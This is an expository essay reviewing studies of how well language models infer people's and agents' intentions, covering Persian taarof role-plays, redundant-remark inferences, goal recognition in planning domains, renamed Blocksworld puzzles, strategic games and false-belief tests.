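Schank illustrated the boundary between scripts and plans with a hungry bear. A bear that takes honey from the same nest every day is following a script, while a bear new to the forest has to make a plan. If the new bear looks up a stored plan for finding food, Schank says, it has "cheated" and used a script after all. Language models are hard to judge by this distinction because their training text contains stored plans for almost everything, including poisoning a rival. A model that explains the arsenic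 correctly could be recalling a stored plan or working one out.

Wrong answers can be more informative, but they have several possible causes. A model may lack a script that everyone in the situation shares. It may apply a script where the facts rule it out. Or the script may not fully determine the answer, and the model may fail to work out the rest from what people want.

### A script from another culture

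At the end of a taxi ride in Iran, the driver may say, "Be my guest this time." The driver still expects the fare, so the passenger should insist on paying. This is *taarof*, a Persian system of ritual politeness in which people refuse offers they want, press offers on others and play down compliments.

Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues (2025), in *We Politely Insist*, tested language models on taarof, the Persian custom of ritual politeness, using 450 role-play scenarios reviewed by five native speakers. Taarof is expected in 70% of the scenarios and inappropriate in the rest. In one, a boss gets up to pour coffee and offers an employee a cup, which the employee should decline at first. In another, an employee has brought traditional tea for everyone at a meeting and offers some to the chief executive, and declining would seem disrespectful. The right reply to an offer of a drink at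 work therefore depends on who is offering and why.

The model plays one of the characters and writes a reply. GPT-4 is told what the custom requires and judges whether the reply does it. Its verdicts matched human verdicts in 94% of 50 cases.

| Respondents | Correct when taarof is expected | Correct when it is out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
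| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| Five language models | 34–42% | 76–93% |

The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3 8B and Dorna, a version of Llama 3 with extra training on Persian text. Someone who had never heard of taarof and simply accepted offers would also do well in the last column, so the models' high scores there don't show that they know when taarof is out of place.

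A missing script seems the obvious explanation for the low scores, but translating the scenarios into Persian raised all of them. On the scenarios that call for taarof, DeepSeek V3 went from 36.6% to 68.6%. GPT-4o gained 33.1 points and Claude 3.5 Haiku 25.2, while Llama 3 and Dorna gained 12.8 and 11.0. The translation added no facts, and the English versions had already said that the scene was in Iran. The three larger models therefore seem to have known much of the script, and the English wording led them to apply a different one. When Gohari Sadr and colleagues deleted the mention of Iran from the English versions, the scores of these three hardly changed, so the models had made little use of it. (The gains cover only scenarios where taarof is right, so a general readiness to refuse and insist could account for some of them.)

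For Llama 3 and Dorna, missing knowledge remains the more likely explanation. On 105 scenarios kept out of the training set, Llama 3's score where taarof was expected rose from 37.2% to 57.6% when the prompt included twelve examples, and to 79.5% after Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The trained model also got 19 of the 27 scenarios without taarof right, up from 17, so it had not simply learnt to refuse everything. This shows that a model can learn the script. But the training and test scenarios came from the same dozen topics, so the result is not evidence that a model could work out the purpose of an unfamiliar ritual.

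There is some evidence that the models can't infer what an agent is trying to do. All five did best on gifts, and Gohari Sadr and colleagues point out that Chinese, Japanese and Arab etiquette also call for refusing a gift at first, so the training text probably describes this custom more often. Some of the correct replies also came from the wrong script. When a woman in a restaurant offered to pay, GPT-4o rightly insisted on paying, but explained that men customarily cover the meal, although nobody had told it that it was playing a man.

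Not every scenario tests inference about intent. In 44% of the scenarios, the model has to begin the ritual itself, for example by making a request indirectly, which depends more on knowing the etiquette than on understanding the other person.

### A remark that the script makes unnecessary

Mary is a journalist who often goes to restaurants after her interviews. Her friend David runs into her as she leaves a Chinese restaurant, and later tells their friend Sally, "She ate there!" Sally would have assumed that anyway. But listeners expect to hear something worth saying, a norm that the philosopher Paul Grice described, so Sally would look for what David was trying to convey by mentioning it. She might infer that Mary usually just has a drink at restaurants, or only interviews people there.

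Kurch, Ryzhova and Demberg (2024), in *Large language models fail to derive atypicality inferences in a human-like manner*, gave 24 stories of this kind to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B. The models rated how often Mary usually eats when she goes to a restaurant, on a scale from 0 to 100. In an earlier experiment with the same stories, people's average rating was 86 without David's remark and 72 with it. None of the models' ratings fell significantly. GPT-3.5's rose from 94 to 97 and Llama 3's from 88 to 95, but neither change was significant. Depending on the model, 29–49% of the explanations included the interpretation that the remark confirmed Mary always eats out, which had not appeared among people.

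The models had the restaurant script, since they gave high ratings without the remark. They could also set it aside, because their ratings dropped when the story said that Mary doesn't like eating out. So Kurch and colleagues asked about the steps of the inference separately:

- Asked whether David's words contained anything redundant, GPT-4 identified the right part in 18 of the 24 stories. It did so in all 24 when told that there was a redundancy.
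- Told that the remark must be new or relevant information, and asked why, it mentioned unusual behaviour in 20 stories.
- Told that Mary probably doesn't eat there as a rule, and asked what she does instead, it gave a sensible alternative in 13.

GPT-4 could therefore do most of the reasoning when someone pointed it to the next step, but without prompting it didn't treat the remark as odd or consider why David had made it. The restaurant script covers what Mary does but not why David would tell Sally, so GPT-4 failed to reason where the script no longer applied.

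Examples in the prompt seemed to cure the problem. After two worked examples, GPT-4's average rating fell from 96 without the remark to 84 with it, and 66% of its explanations drew the human inference. But both examples contained a redundant remark and a lowered rating, which GPT-4 could copy. When one of them instead contained an informative remark ("She got to see their kitchen!"), the two kinds of remark no longer had significantly different effects on its ratings, at 92 and 95. In another variation, the examples combined a rating of 100% with an explanation that the person seldom does the thing, and GPT-4 mostly reproduced this contradiction. (It did so less often when the explanation spelt out that the habit was usual and the remark suggested an exception.)

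These models are old. *Unpredictable But Expected* (Liu, Oh and Demberg, 2026) tested newer ones, GPT-5 and two Qwen reasoning models, on a related problem. If a story introduces Mary as a surprising person, readers find it easier to take in that she dug a hole with a fork than with a shovel. The reasoning models also rated the fork as more expected. They had more trouble when the context gave subtler reasons to expect something odd. Liu and colleagues analysed 760 summaries of the models' reasoning about the odd version. The share in which the models concluded that the odd detail didn't fit was 8% when the story called Mary surprising, 57% when she was recounting a dream, and 88% when the only hint was a construction like "What she was digging the hole with was...". With that construction, the models missed the hint in 99% of summaries.

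The dream result looks like a script applied too readily, since people in dreams needn't dig holes the usual way. However, a dream is no particular reason to expect a fork either, and dreams also had the weakest effect on people's reading times. The study shows that newer models can override a script when the text explicitly signals that something unusual may happen. It didn't repeat the test with David's remark, which contains no such signal.

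### New stories about old situations

Another way to limit how much scripts help a model is to write new stories. Psychologists have used the Strange Stories, short tales about why people say and do things, since 1994. In one of them, an army captures an enemy soldier and asks where his side's tanks are. His captors expect him to lie, so he truthfully says the tanks are in the mountains, to make them look by the sea. A model could recognise this double bluff from its training text. It could also recognise the well-known false-belief stories, in which a character doesn't know that an object has moved.

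Babarczy, Lukács and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Possess a Theory of Mind?*, compared five models with 30 Hungarian students who spoke fluent English. The researchers removed repeated clues, explicit mentions of mental states and words such as "so" from the stories. This lowered the scores of Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Phi 3 much more than the students' scores, which suggests that these small models had relied on the wording. The scores of GPT-4o and the students did not change significantly. But a double bluff is a familiar plot even with fewer hints, and GPT-4o may have already known it.

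In another version, Babarczy and colleagues added supposedly irrelevant facts, and the students did significantly worse. One of these facts, that the prisoner had a serious concussion, may have been relevant, because a confused man might blurt out the truth. GPT-4o's decline was smaller and not significant, but it also didn't differ significantly from the students' decline.

They also wrote six stories about imaginary animals, so that readers couldn't rely on ready-made knowledge, much as meaningless names prevent this in a planning puzzle. In one story, "floots" climb so high that the thin air makes them drowsy, and scavengers that climb badly eat them without hunting. The reader has to explain how (presumably the drowsy floots fall). These stories were the hardest for everyone. The students averaged 1.52 out of 2 and GPT-4o averaged 1.43, while both averaged at least 1.84 on each of the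 other kinds of story. GPT-4o could evidently reason without a stored explanation about as well as the students could. But these stories are about physical causes, and the questions about human intentions all came from the old set.

*INTUIT*, a test battery by Prunty, O'Flynn and colleagues, includes new stories about intentions. The team wrote 24 story templates without help from a language model, and a program filled in names, places and objects to produce 5,760 multiple-choice items. Each template has an inference version and a control version with nearly the same text. In one pair, somebody either drops a glass ornament or puts it down gently, and the question is what happens to it. Some items include explanatory sentences that make them easier or distracting sentences that make them harder.

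The study compared 147 people with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and o3-mini. On stories that required a single inference, people were about as accurate on the inference versions as on the controls. Having to infer an intention reduced GPT-4o's accuracy by 10 percentage points more than people's, GPT-4o-mini's by 19 and GPT-4.1-mini's by 23. The figure for o3-mini is apparently 28, though the paper labels it as GPT-4.1-mini's. Having to infer a feeling instead raised the models' accuracy by 7–15 points relative to people's, so their difficulty with intentions doesn't extend to all mental states.

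It isn't clear what caused the failures on intentions. All four models answered 96% of simple comprehension questions correctly, but only 59–77% of questions about the necessary background knowledge, such as which objects are fragile, with GPT-4o scoring lowest. Missing knowledge may explain some of the errors that look like bad reasoning. The situations are also everyday ones, so a model can still apply its scripts to text it has never seen. Applying a script too readily would cause the most errors when one phrase changes the outcome. Prunty and colleagues give "as they were watching" and "as they were looking away" as an example of how subtle the details can be. But the published scores don't show how often a model gave the answer that was correct for the other version.

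GPT-4o was also sensitive to changes that have nothing to do with the characters in the stories. Its accuracy fell by about 6 points with the heaviest spelling errors and by 5 with irregular capitals. Prunty and colleagues didn't give the misspelt stories to people, who might have found them harder too.

### People rely on scripts too

Following a script is often sensible, and people's errors show how much they depend on scripts. Bower, Black and Turner (1979) found that people who had read stories about visits to the dentist and to the doctor mixed them up in memory. Schank had assumed a separate script for each situation, and he took this result as evidence against his theory. He proposed that memory has layers. One holds what happens at the dentist's, a more general one what happens at any health professional's office, and one above that how to get an organisation to solve a problem. The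 top layer is close to what he had called a plan. If he was right, there is no sharp line between following a script and reasoning without one. A patient at an unfamiliar kind of clinic does some of each, and a model that adapts a script about dentists may be doing the same.

People also apply the wrong script in an unfamiliar culture. In the taarof study, the non-Iranians did about as well as the best model when taarof was expected. In one scenario, a guest has already declined chocolate several times, and the host says, "I won't take no for an answer." By Persian custom the guest should now accept a piece, even without meaning to eat it. One participant replied, "Excuse me? I said no!" Others insisted on paying a woman's bill because they thought a gentleman should, and GPT-4o gave the same reason. These people could reason about intentions, but they made the wrong assumptions about what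 a host's insistence means. The same errors in a model are therefore weak evidence that it can't reason about intentions.

People also draw different conclusions about Mary from David's remark. Liu and Demberg (2026), in *Modeling individual and item differences in atypicality inferences with ACT-R*, analysed 1,056 answers from 193 people to the same 24 stories, leaving out unclear answers. In half of the answers, people inferred that the event was unusual for the character. In another 43% they gave the ordinary reading, for instance that people go to restaurants to eat, and in 7% they considered the inference but rejected it. The average fall from 86 to 72 therefore combines people who lowered their ratings a lot with people who hardly lowered them, and a single answer like the models' could pass for a person's.

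When the prompt contained no examples, only 4–8% of the models' explanations included the inference. Among people's answers, the share ranged from 15% to 71%, depending on the story.

Liu and Demberg explain the variation among people by how long they keep looking for an interpretation that makes sense. In their simulation, a reader tries the literal meaning first, finds it uninformative, and then tries others, such as that Mary usually only has a drink, until one explains the remark or the reader gives up. They set each simulated reader's persistence from a real participant's score on a test of abstract reasoning, because people with higher scores draw the inference more often. This improved the simulation's predictions of who would draw the inference. By contrast, in the study with the fork and the shovel, Liu and colleagues found that letting reasoning models reason for longer made little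 consistent difference when the hint was only a grammatical construction or the fact that two people were having a conversation.

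## Recognising a goal from a sequence of actions

An agent's goal is less open to dispute when the agent is a planning program than when it is a character in a story, because the experimenter chose the program's goal. The experimenter can also reveal the program's actions a few at a time and check whether an observer's guesses improve.

Researchers call this task *goal recognition*. Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, define a problem of this kind by four things:

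- a *domain*, which lists the possible actions, what each one requires and what it changes;
- a starting state;
- a set of candidate goals, one of which is the agent's;
- a list of observed actions, in the right order but possibly with gaps.

The observer has to pick the most likely candidate goal. The missing steps can be anywhere in the plan, so an observer who sees 10% of a ten-step plan sees one step, which could be any of the ten.

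According to *Landmark-Based Plan Recognition* (2016), most plan-recognition programs relied on a library of all the plans for each goal. Such a library is much like a collection of scripts, and it does not help a program recognise a plan that is missing from it. A program that has the domain's rules can instead work out what each goal requires.

### Counting the steps an agent can't avoid

One way to use the rules is to look for *landmarks*, which are actions that every plan for a goal must include. (Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi (2019), in *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning*, also count facts that must be true at some point along the way.) Each candidate goal G then gets a score:

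score(G) = landmarks of G observed so far / all landmarks of G

The method returns the goal with the highest score, or several goals if they tie.

Suppose blocks A, B and C are on a table, and a robot hand can hold one block at a time. It can pick a block up from the table, put it down, stack it on another block or lift it off again. The observer knows that the hand has one of three goals:

- *ABC*: a tower with A on B and B on C
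- *CBA*: a tower with C on B and B on A
- *AB*: A on B, with C anywhere

Every plan for ABC must include picking up B, stacking B on C, picking up A and stacking A on B, so ABC has four landmarks. CBA also has four, and AB has two (picking up A and stacking it on B). The table shows the scores when the hand is building ABC by the shortest route.

| Observed actions | ABC | CBA | AB |
|---|---|---|---|
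| Pick up B | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0/2 |
| Pick up B, stack B on C | 2/4 | 1/4 | 0/2 |
| Stack A on B | 1/4 | 0/4 | 1/2 |
| All four actions | 4/4 | 1/4 | 2/2 |

The first action alone leaves a tie between the two towers, and the second breaks it. But an observer who sees only the last action will choose AB, because AB has a shorter list and one action is a larger share of it. Even with all four actions, ABC and AB tie. Someone who only wanted A on B would have had no reason to put B on C first, so under Bayes' rule that action would make AB less likely. It doesn't lower AB's landmark score, which measures progress towards a goal but not wasted effort.

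Finding every landmark can be as hard as planning, so in practice programs use a quick approximation. Pereira and colleagues found that landmark methods were about as accurate as the best alternatives of the time, often more so, and substantially faster. They are therefore a demanding standard for a language model not trained on the task.

### Four models in four domains

Gusmão and colleagues compared the landmark method with GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen 3.5-9B. The last two are small open-weight models. They took their problems from four domains in a public collection:

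| Domain | What the agent does | Candidate goals | Actions in full plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks World | Rearranges lettered blocks | 20.3 | 14.5 |
| Campus | Follows a short routine | 2.0 | 5.4 |
| Driverlog | Moves drivers, trucks and packages | 7.1 | 21.7 |
| Dock-Worker Robots | Moves many interdependent objects | 7.3 | 51.9 |

The numbers are averages per problem. There were 429 problems at each of four levels, with 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the actions visible, and 163 problems with all of the actions visible. More than half of the problems at every level came from Blocks World.

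The prompt contained the rules, the starting state, the candidate goals and the observed actions, but no worked examples. Each model had to give every candidate a probability, list the goal or goals with the highest probability, and then explain its reasoning. An answer counted as correct if the true goal was on the model's list.

*Accuracy* is the percentage of problems with a correct answer. *Precision* also accounts for the list's length. A correct list of one goal scores 100%, a correct list of four scores 25%, and a list without the true goal scores zero.

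| Recogniser | Accuracy: 10% seen | 30% | 50% | 70% | 100% | Precision: 10% seen | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark method | 44.8 | 59.4 | 69.0 | 87.4 | 98.8 | 39.4 | 89.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3 | 68.5 | 76.7 | 85.5 | 96.9 | 27.6 | 94.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3 | 37.1 | 45.5 | 55.0 | 78.5 | 14.9 | 66.3 |
| GPT-4o | 44.3 | 31.9 | 36.4 | 37.5 | 44.8 | 16.4 | 32.1 |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3.0 | 7.0 | 6.8 | 21.2 | 24.5 | 3.0 | 23.9 |

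Qwen often returned nothing, and its results mostly reflect these missing answers. One of its complete responses was "You put x on table." On Campus, it was right every time when given 70% of the actions but never when given all of them.

The other three models differ in how much they gain from seeing more actions. An observer who relies only on the prior, like the one who says "coffee" every morning, gives the same answer however many actions they see, so their accuracy stays flat. An observer who weighs the actions should improve, because each new action makes some goals less plausible. Gusmão and colleagues therefore conclude that GPT-4o depends on prior knowledge of the domain, while GPT-OSS and, to a lesser degree, GPT-5.4 can combine new evidence.

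GPT-4o did even worse than its average accuracy indicates. Its accuracy was the same at both ends of the curve partly because Campus, where it was always right, makes up a larger share of the problems with full lists. With constant shares, its accuracy would have fallen from 44% to 41%. In Dock-Worker Robots, it fell from 36% to 25%.

### Why accuracy needs precision beside it

A recogniser can reach 100% accuracy by listing every candidate. GPT-OSS did this on one Blocks World problem, where it classified the observed actions as illegal and gave all 21 goals the same probability. That answer counts as correct but has a precision of 5%. With 10% of the actions visible, GPT-OSS listed 4.9 goals on average and the landmark method only 1.3, so GPT-OSS was more accurate (67% against 45%) but less precise (28% against 39%). With all the actions visible, GPT-OSS was more precise, because the landmark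 method still returned ties like the one between ABC and AB.

List length also explains the dip in the middle of two curves. Between the 10% and 30% levels, GPT-5.4's average list shrank from 4.6 goals to 2.0. Its accuracy fell by ten points because the shorter list gave it fewer chances to be right, but its precision rose from 15% to 22%, which shows that it was making better use of the evidence.

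The same argument suggests that GPT-4o made some use of the actions. In Blocks World it listed 5.3 goals on average when it saw 10% of the actions and 2.0 when it saw all of them. If it had shortened its lists without regard to the actions, its accuracy would have dropped by more than half. Instead, its accuracy fell only from 43.5% to 41.3%, and its precision rose from 14% to 26%. Accuracy can therefore stay flat even when a model uses some of the evidence to narrow its answer.

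Another advantage of precision is that random guessing gives roughly the same score however many goals the guesser lists. That score is about one divided by the number of candidates, or 5% in Blocks World and 14% in Dock-Worker Robots. GPT-4o did better than guessing in Blocks World, so it learned something from the actions there. In Dock-Worker Robots it did no better than guessing, with a precision of 16% when given a tenth of the actions and 13% when given all of them.

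It is also doubtful that GPT-4o falls back on knowledge of the world, because nothing about the world makes a tower with M on O more likely than one with O on M. Gusmão and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o tended to favour the first goal on the list, which would also produce a flat curve. They didn't vary the order of the goals, so they can't say how much of the result this tendency explains.

### What a rising curve measures

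When every action is visible, the observer hardly needs to infer intent, because it can follow the actions from the starting state and check which candidate goal is true at the end. Gusmão and colleagues report that GPT-OSS largely worked this way, calculating the state after the observed actions and counting how many facts of each candidate goal were true in it. This method uses the observed actions, so its accuracy rises as more of them are visible. But it includes no account of how an agent would reach a goal, and it goes wrong when the last visible action is only an intermediate step. In one problem, GPT-OSS chose a goal because all four of its facts were already true, though the agent was still working towards another.

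GPT-5.4 made the opposite mistake in a problem with a complete list. The agent stacked block U on T, then C on U. One candidate goal was exactly this tower, C on U on T. GPT-5.4 identified the match but chose a taller tower, C on U on R on T, on the grounds that the actions looked like part of a larger construction. An agent that wanted R directly on T would not have begun by putting U there, since it would later have to take U off. Inverse planning counts this kind of wasted effort against a goal.

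So the right-hand end of the curve mainly tests whether a model can keep track of where the blocks are. This isn't trivial, since GPT-5.4 misplaced one block in a ten-block tower even after reading every move. The middle of the curve is a better test of inferring intent, because the observer has to imagine what came before, between and after the visible actions. With half the actions visible, GPT-OSS had higher accuracy than the landmark method (77% against 69%) but lower precision (54% against 64%).

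### Was it a fair comparison?

GPT-OSS wrote far more than the other two models, averaging between 6,800 and 11,200 tokens (words or pieces of words) per problem, six to nine times as many as GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 wrote about 1,200, little more than it takes to list fourteen candidates with their probabilities and add a paragraph of explanation. On Campus, which has only two candidates, it wrote about half as much. GPT-5.4 therefore probably did little or no reasoning before it answered.

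Gusmão and colleagues asked for the probabilities before the explanation so that writing the explanation couldn't change them. This works for a model that starts its answer straight away, but GPT-OSS reasons at length first, so it could compare the candidate goals before giving any probabilities. The gap between GPT-OSS and GPT-5.4 may therefore reflect the amount of reasoning before the answer more than skill at combining evidence. Extra tokens aren't sufficient, since Qwen used even more than GPT-OSS, but they may be necessary for plans of fifty steps. With complete lists of actions, GPT-5.4 was right in 96% of the Driverlog problems but only 54% of those in Dock-Worker Robots, where the plans are more than twice as long.

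Comparing GPT-5.4 with GPT-4o avoids most of this problem, because both wrote about a thousand tokens. With complete lists, GPT-5.4 was right 79% of the time and GPT-4o 45%, so something other than answer length must explain the difference.

The prompt also described the observations as "a simple list of executed actions" without mentioning that some might be missing. A list with gaps often looks impossible. For instance, an agent that lifts block A off C and then picks up P seems to be holding two blocks if the list omits the step where it put A down. GPT-5.4 pointed out the conflict in that example, reasoned from the remaining actions and found the right goal. GPT-OSS sometimes ignored such conflicts and sometimes gave up, as when it rated 21 goals equal. Qwen declared one list invalid and refused to continue.

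Telling the models that the lists had gaps might have raised their scores at the lower levels. Complete lists have no gaps, so the omission can't explain GPT-4o's 45% on them, but it could explain part of the rise in the other two curves. As more actions become visible, a model gets more evidence and fewer contradictions, and the experiment doesn't separate these two effects.

### Renaming the actions

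The rules in these problems use ordinary words such as "stack" and "pick up", so a model may rely on what it learned about stacking in training and hardly use the rules in the prompt. Planning researchers check for this by *renaming* the actions and relations, and sometimes the objects, while leaving the rules otherwise unchanged. In Mystery Blocksworld, for example, "pick up" becomes "attack" and "on top of" becomes "craves". Every plan that solves the original problem also solves the renamed one after the same word swaps, so a program that uses only the rules does equally well on both.

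Older models do much worse when the names change. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on 300 four-block puzzles in which the model had to produce the plan itself. When the names were changed, GPT-4.1 fell from 92% to 18%, and QwQ-32B, an open-weight model that reasons before answering, fell from 96% to 35%. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) replaced the names gradually in the same 40 problems. Qwen 2.5-72B solved 67.5% with the original names, 62.5% with a quarter of them replaced, 47.5% with half, 37.5% with three quarters and 40% with all of them replaced. The small sample makes the individual steps unreliable, but the overall decline is fairly clear, and the model never refused to try.

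QwQ-32B's score varied from 5% to 47% depending on which of fifteen sets of new names was used. It did worst with names that had a logic of their own, such as "open" and "close" or a set of gardening terms, and better with unrelated words. Renaming can therefore add a misleading cue as well as remove a helpful one, and a low score doesn't show which of these hurt the model. Given a set of random strings, QwQ-32B recognised the puzzle as Blocksworld and translated the strings back, presumably because it had seen a disguised version in training.

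The strongest model in Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, lost very little when the names of actions, relations and objects all became random strings. These are the numbers of tasks solved out of 360:

| Model | Ordinary names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
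| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |

Gemini's reasoning shows that it often recognised a disguised domain from its structure, but only in four of the eight domains. It lost seven tasks in each group of four, so recognising the domain doesn't seem to be what kept its score up.

Gusmão and colleagues didn't test renaming in goal recognition, which they list as future work. They say that planning performance "collapses" when names are disguised, and take this as a sign that models exploit world knowledge. That fits GPT-4.1 but not Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it would be rash to predict that GPT-OSS's curve would flatten under new names.

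Even with new names, a model could also guess the goal by matching labels. The action "stack A on S" and the goal "A on S" share two labels in the same order, and they would still match if the blocks were renamed consistently. A model that only matched labels would improve as it saw more actions, but it would fail when the agent built something and took it apart again, which happens in some of the longer Blocks World plans.

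A renamed test would also need to let every model reason at length before answering. QwQ-32B's successful solutions to the disguised puzzles typically took 15,000 to 20,000 tokens. Kharlapenko and colleagues examined the model's internal activations and found that its representations of the same action under different names grew more alike as it reasoned. When they inserted representations from late in the reasoning into an early stage, accuracy rose from 33% to as much as 43%. The model seems to work out what a disguised action name such as "attack" means by using it, and a model that has to answer at once has little opportunity to do this.

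### Predicting what players will do

Stacking blocks involves no greed or caution, but much human behaviour does. In the Social Prediction Game, an observer watches a player choose again and again whether to cooperate with an opponent, and predicts each choice. The payoffs change every round. A cautious player may cooperate under one set of payoffs and refuse under another, so predicting that the player will repeat the last choice doesn't work. The observer has to find a motive that explains both choices. Van Baar and colleagues (2021) studied 501 people and found that they predicted players accurately by learning such motives. (The players in the original game were programs. Some followed strategies found among people, such as a greedy or a cautious one, and others followed artificial strategies.)

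In the Inspection Game, the same player is then an employee who can work or shirk, and the observer is an employer who can pay for an inspection. A greedy employee will probably shirk and a cautious one will probably work, so an employer who has learnt the player's motive can judge whether an inspection is worth paying for. Van Baar's participants who had identified the motive played more strategically against the same player in a new context.

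In *Can Large Language Models Infer Human Actions and Motives?*, Shrestha, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave both games to several recent models. The best came close to human accuracy in the Social Prediction Game, but the models didn't improve over the rounds. In the Inspection Game, they failed to apply what they had seen of the player's motives.

This curve is flat, like GPT-4o's, and a prior explains it more convincingly here than in Blocks World. Some motives are more common than others, and a model can learn from its training text how people usually behave in such games. It would then start well with any player without having learnt anything about that particular player. An average over all rounds would hide the difference between such a model and a person who starts out worse and improves.

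*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found more adaptation in a different version of the Inspection Game. The language model played the employee for 150 rounds, and the employer was a computer program that adjusted to the employee's expectations. GPT-5 earned about as much as the 67 human participants, while GPT-4.1, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.0 Flash earned clearly less. In rock-paper-scissors, with the moves renamed J, Q and Z, GPT-5 adapted to increasingly sophisticated opponents and did better than people.

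The three weaker models earned much more when Sohail and colleagues had them predict the employer's move and then derived each model's move from its prediction. GPT-4.1 caught up with the human participants. It predicted the employer better than chance, while DeepSeek did no better than chance and Gemini did worse, yet both of those models still earned more than before. Groups that changed their move more often also tended to earn more, so part of the benefit may have come from being less predictable.

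Earnings in such a game are therefore an indirect measure of how well a model infers its opponent's strategy. The opponents were also algorithms with a fixed way of playing, and GPT-5 played dozens of rounds against each. Sohail and colleagues didn't test whether it could use what it had learnt about an opponent in a different game, which the models in Shrestha and colleagues' study failed to do.

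## Do a model's predictions and explanations of behaviour agree?

An observer can be good at predicting what people do and still explain it badly. Inverse planning prevents this mismatch because it uses the same likelihoods to predict actions from goals and to infer goals from actions. For example, an observer might expect people who want coffee to go into the café, but become surer that a woman wants coffee when she walks past it. These two judgements rely on incompatible assumptions about how people act, even if each sounds sensible on its own.

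Early tests of language models mostly asked about one kind of mental state, false belief, and didn't compare a model's predictions of behaviour with its explanations. Researchers then disagreed about what the correct answers showed.

### The dispute over false beliefs

In one classic story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She can't see inside, so she believes it contains chocolate. In another, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school, and Mark then moves the cat to a box. When John returns, he will look for the cat in the basket. Psychologists use such stories to ask children what a character believes or will do, because the right answer differs from what the child knows to be true.

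In 2023 Kosinski gave the stories to GPT-3.5, which assigned "chocolate" a probability of 99% and "basket" 98%, and concluded that the best models matched nine-year-olds. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, then changed a few facts so that the character in question no longer had a false belief. GPT-3.5 kept giving the old answer:

| Change to the story | Probability of the old answer |
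|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% |
| A friend Sam believes has told her it is popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | 94% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% |

A model that attributes a false belief to everyone would pass all the original stories and fail all the altered ones. Ullman argues that such failures should count for more than an average score. If a machine gets 100 small multiplications right but fails on 213 × 261, it has probably memorised answers, and a score of 99% would hide this. Kosinski had argued that either the models have a theory of mind or psychologists need to rethink their tests. Ullman replies that a test can be valid for people and still prove little about a machine, which may reach the same answers by another method.

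GPT-3.5's answers depended on how Ullman worded the question. With the transparent bag, the model completed "She believes that the bag is full of" with "chocolate", but it completed "She loves eating" with "popcorn" (58%, against 36% for "chocolate"). It gave a 99% probability that Mark "thinks" the cat is in the basket, but only a 54% probability that he would look there.

Some of the failures may have more to do with understanding transparency than with reasoning about minds. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, altered the transparent-container story step by step and found that models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container knows what is in it. Stating this explicitly removed many of the errors, according to Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*. But missing this inference can't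 explain why models predict that Sam would be fooled by a label she wrote herself.

GPT-4 did better. In a later study, Kosinski used 40 new stories and also had models answer matching stories in which the belief was true. Keller and Eisenmann report that GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, compared models with 1,907 people on a broader set of tests, including irony, hints and the Strange Stories. GPT-4 matched or exceeded people on every test except the one on faux pas.

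In one of the faux pas stories, Lisa tells Jill that her curtains are horrible, and Jill has only just bought them. GPT-4 recognised that the remark would hurt, but when asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, it usually replied that the story didn't say. When Strachan and colleagues asked instead whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know, GPT-4 answered correctly every time, so its earlier answers evidently reflected caution about committing to a conclusion. LLaMA2-70B, a weaker model, had outscored people on the original question, apparently because it tended to assume that characters didn't know the relevant fact.

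Strachan and colleagues also gave altered false-belief stories to 757 people. The GPT models did poorly, as Ullman had found, but the people failed half of the alterations too. An error on one of these stories therefore does not by itself show that a model or a person lacks a theory of mind.

### What language statistics and training explain

Most of this dispute concerned a few commercial models whose training text outsiders can't inspect. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, instead tested 41 open-weight models on 192 passages about moved objects. The character watches the move in half of the passages, so a model that always attributed a false belief would score only 50%. The models averaged 56.4% and the best reached 74.5%, compared with 82.7% for people. Whether the character had seen the move made a statistically reliable difference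 to the answers of 14 models. Accuracy was about eight percentage points higher for each tenfold increase in model size.

Trott and colleagues used the models to measure how much a learner can pick up from word patterns alone. If such patterns fully explained people's answers, knowing what the character saw should not improve predictions based on a model's probabilities. It improved them a lot for every model. The word patterns these models learned therefore explain some but not all of people's sensitivity to belief. The study left out the leading commercial models, and stronger models might explain the rest.

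Word patterns can account for a smaller effect. Both people and models were more likely to attribute a false belief when the last sentence said that John "thinks" the book is somewhere than when it said that he looks for it. The effect in people was almost exactly in the middle of the models' range. The wording may matter because writers tend to use "thinks" when the thought is doubtful or wrong. This may also be why GPT-3.5 was much more confident about what Mark thinks than about where he would look.

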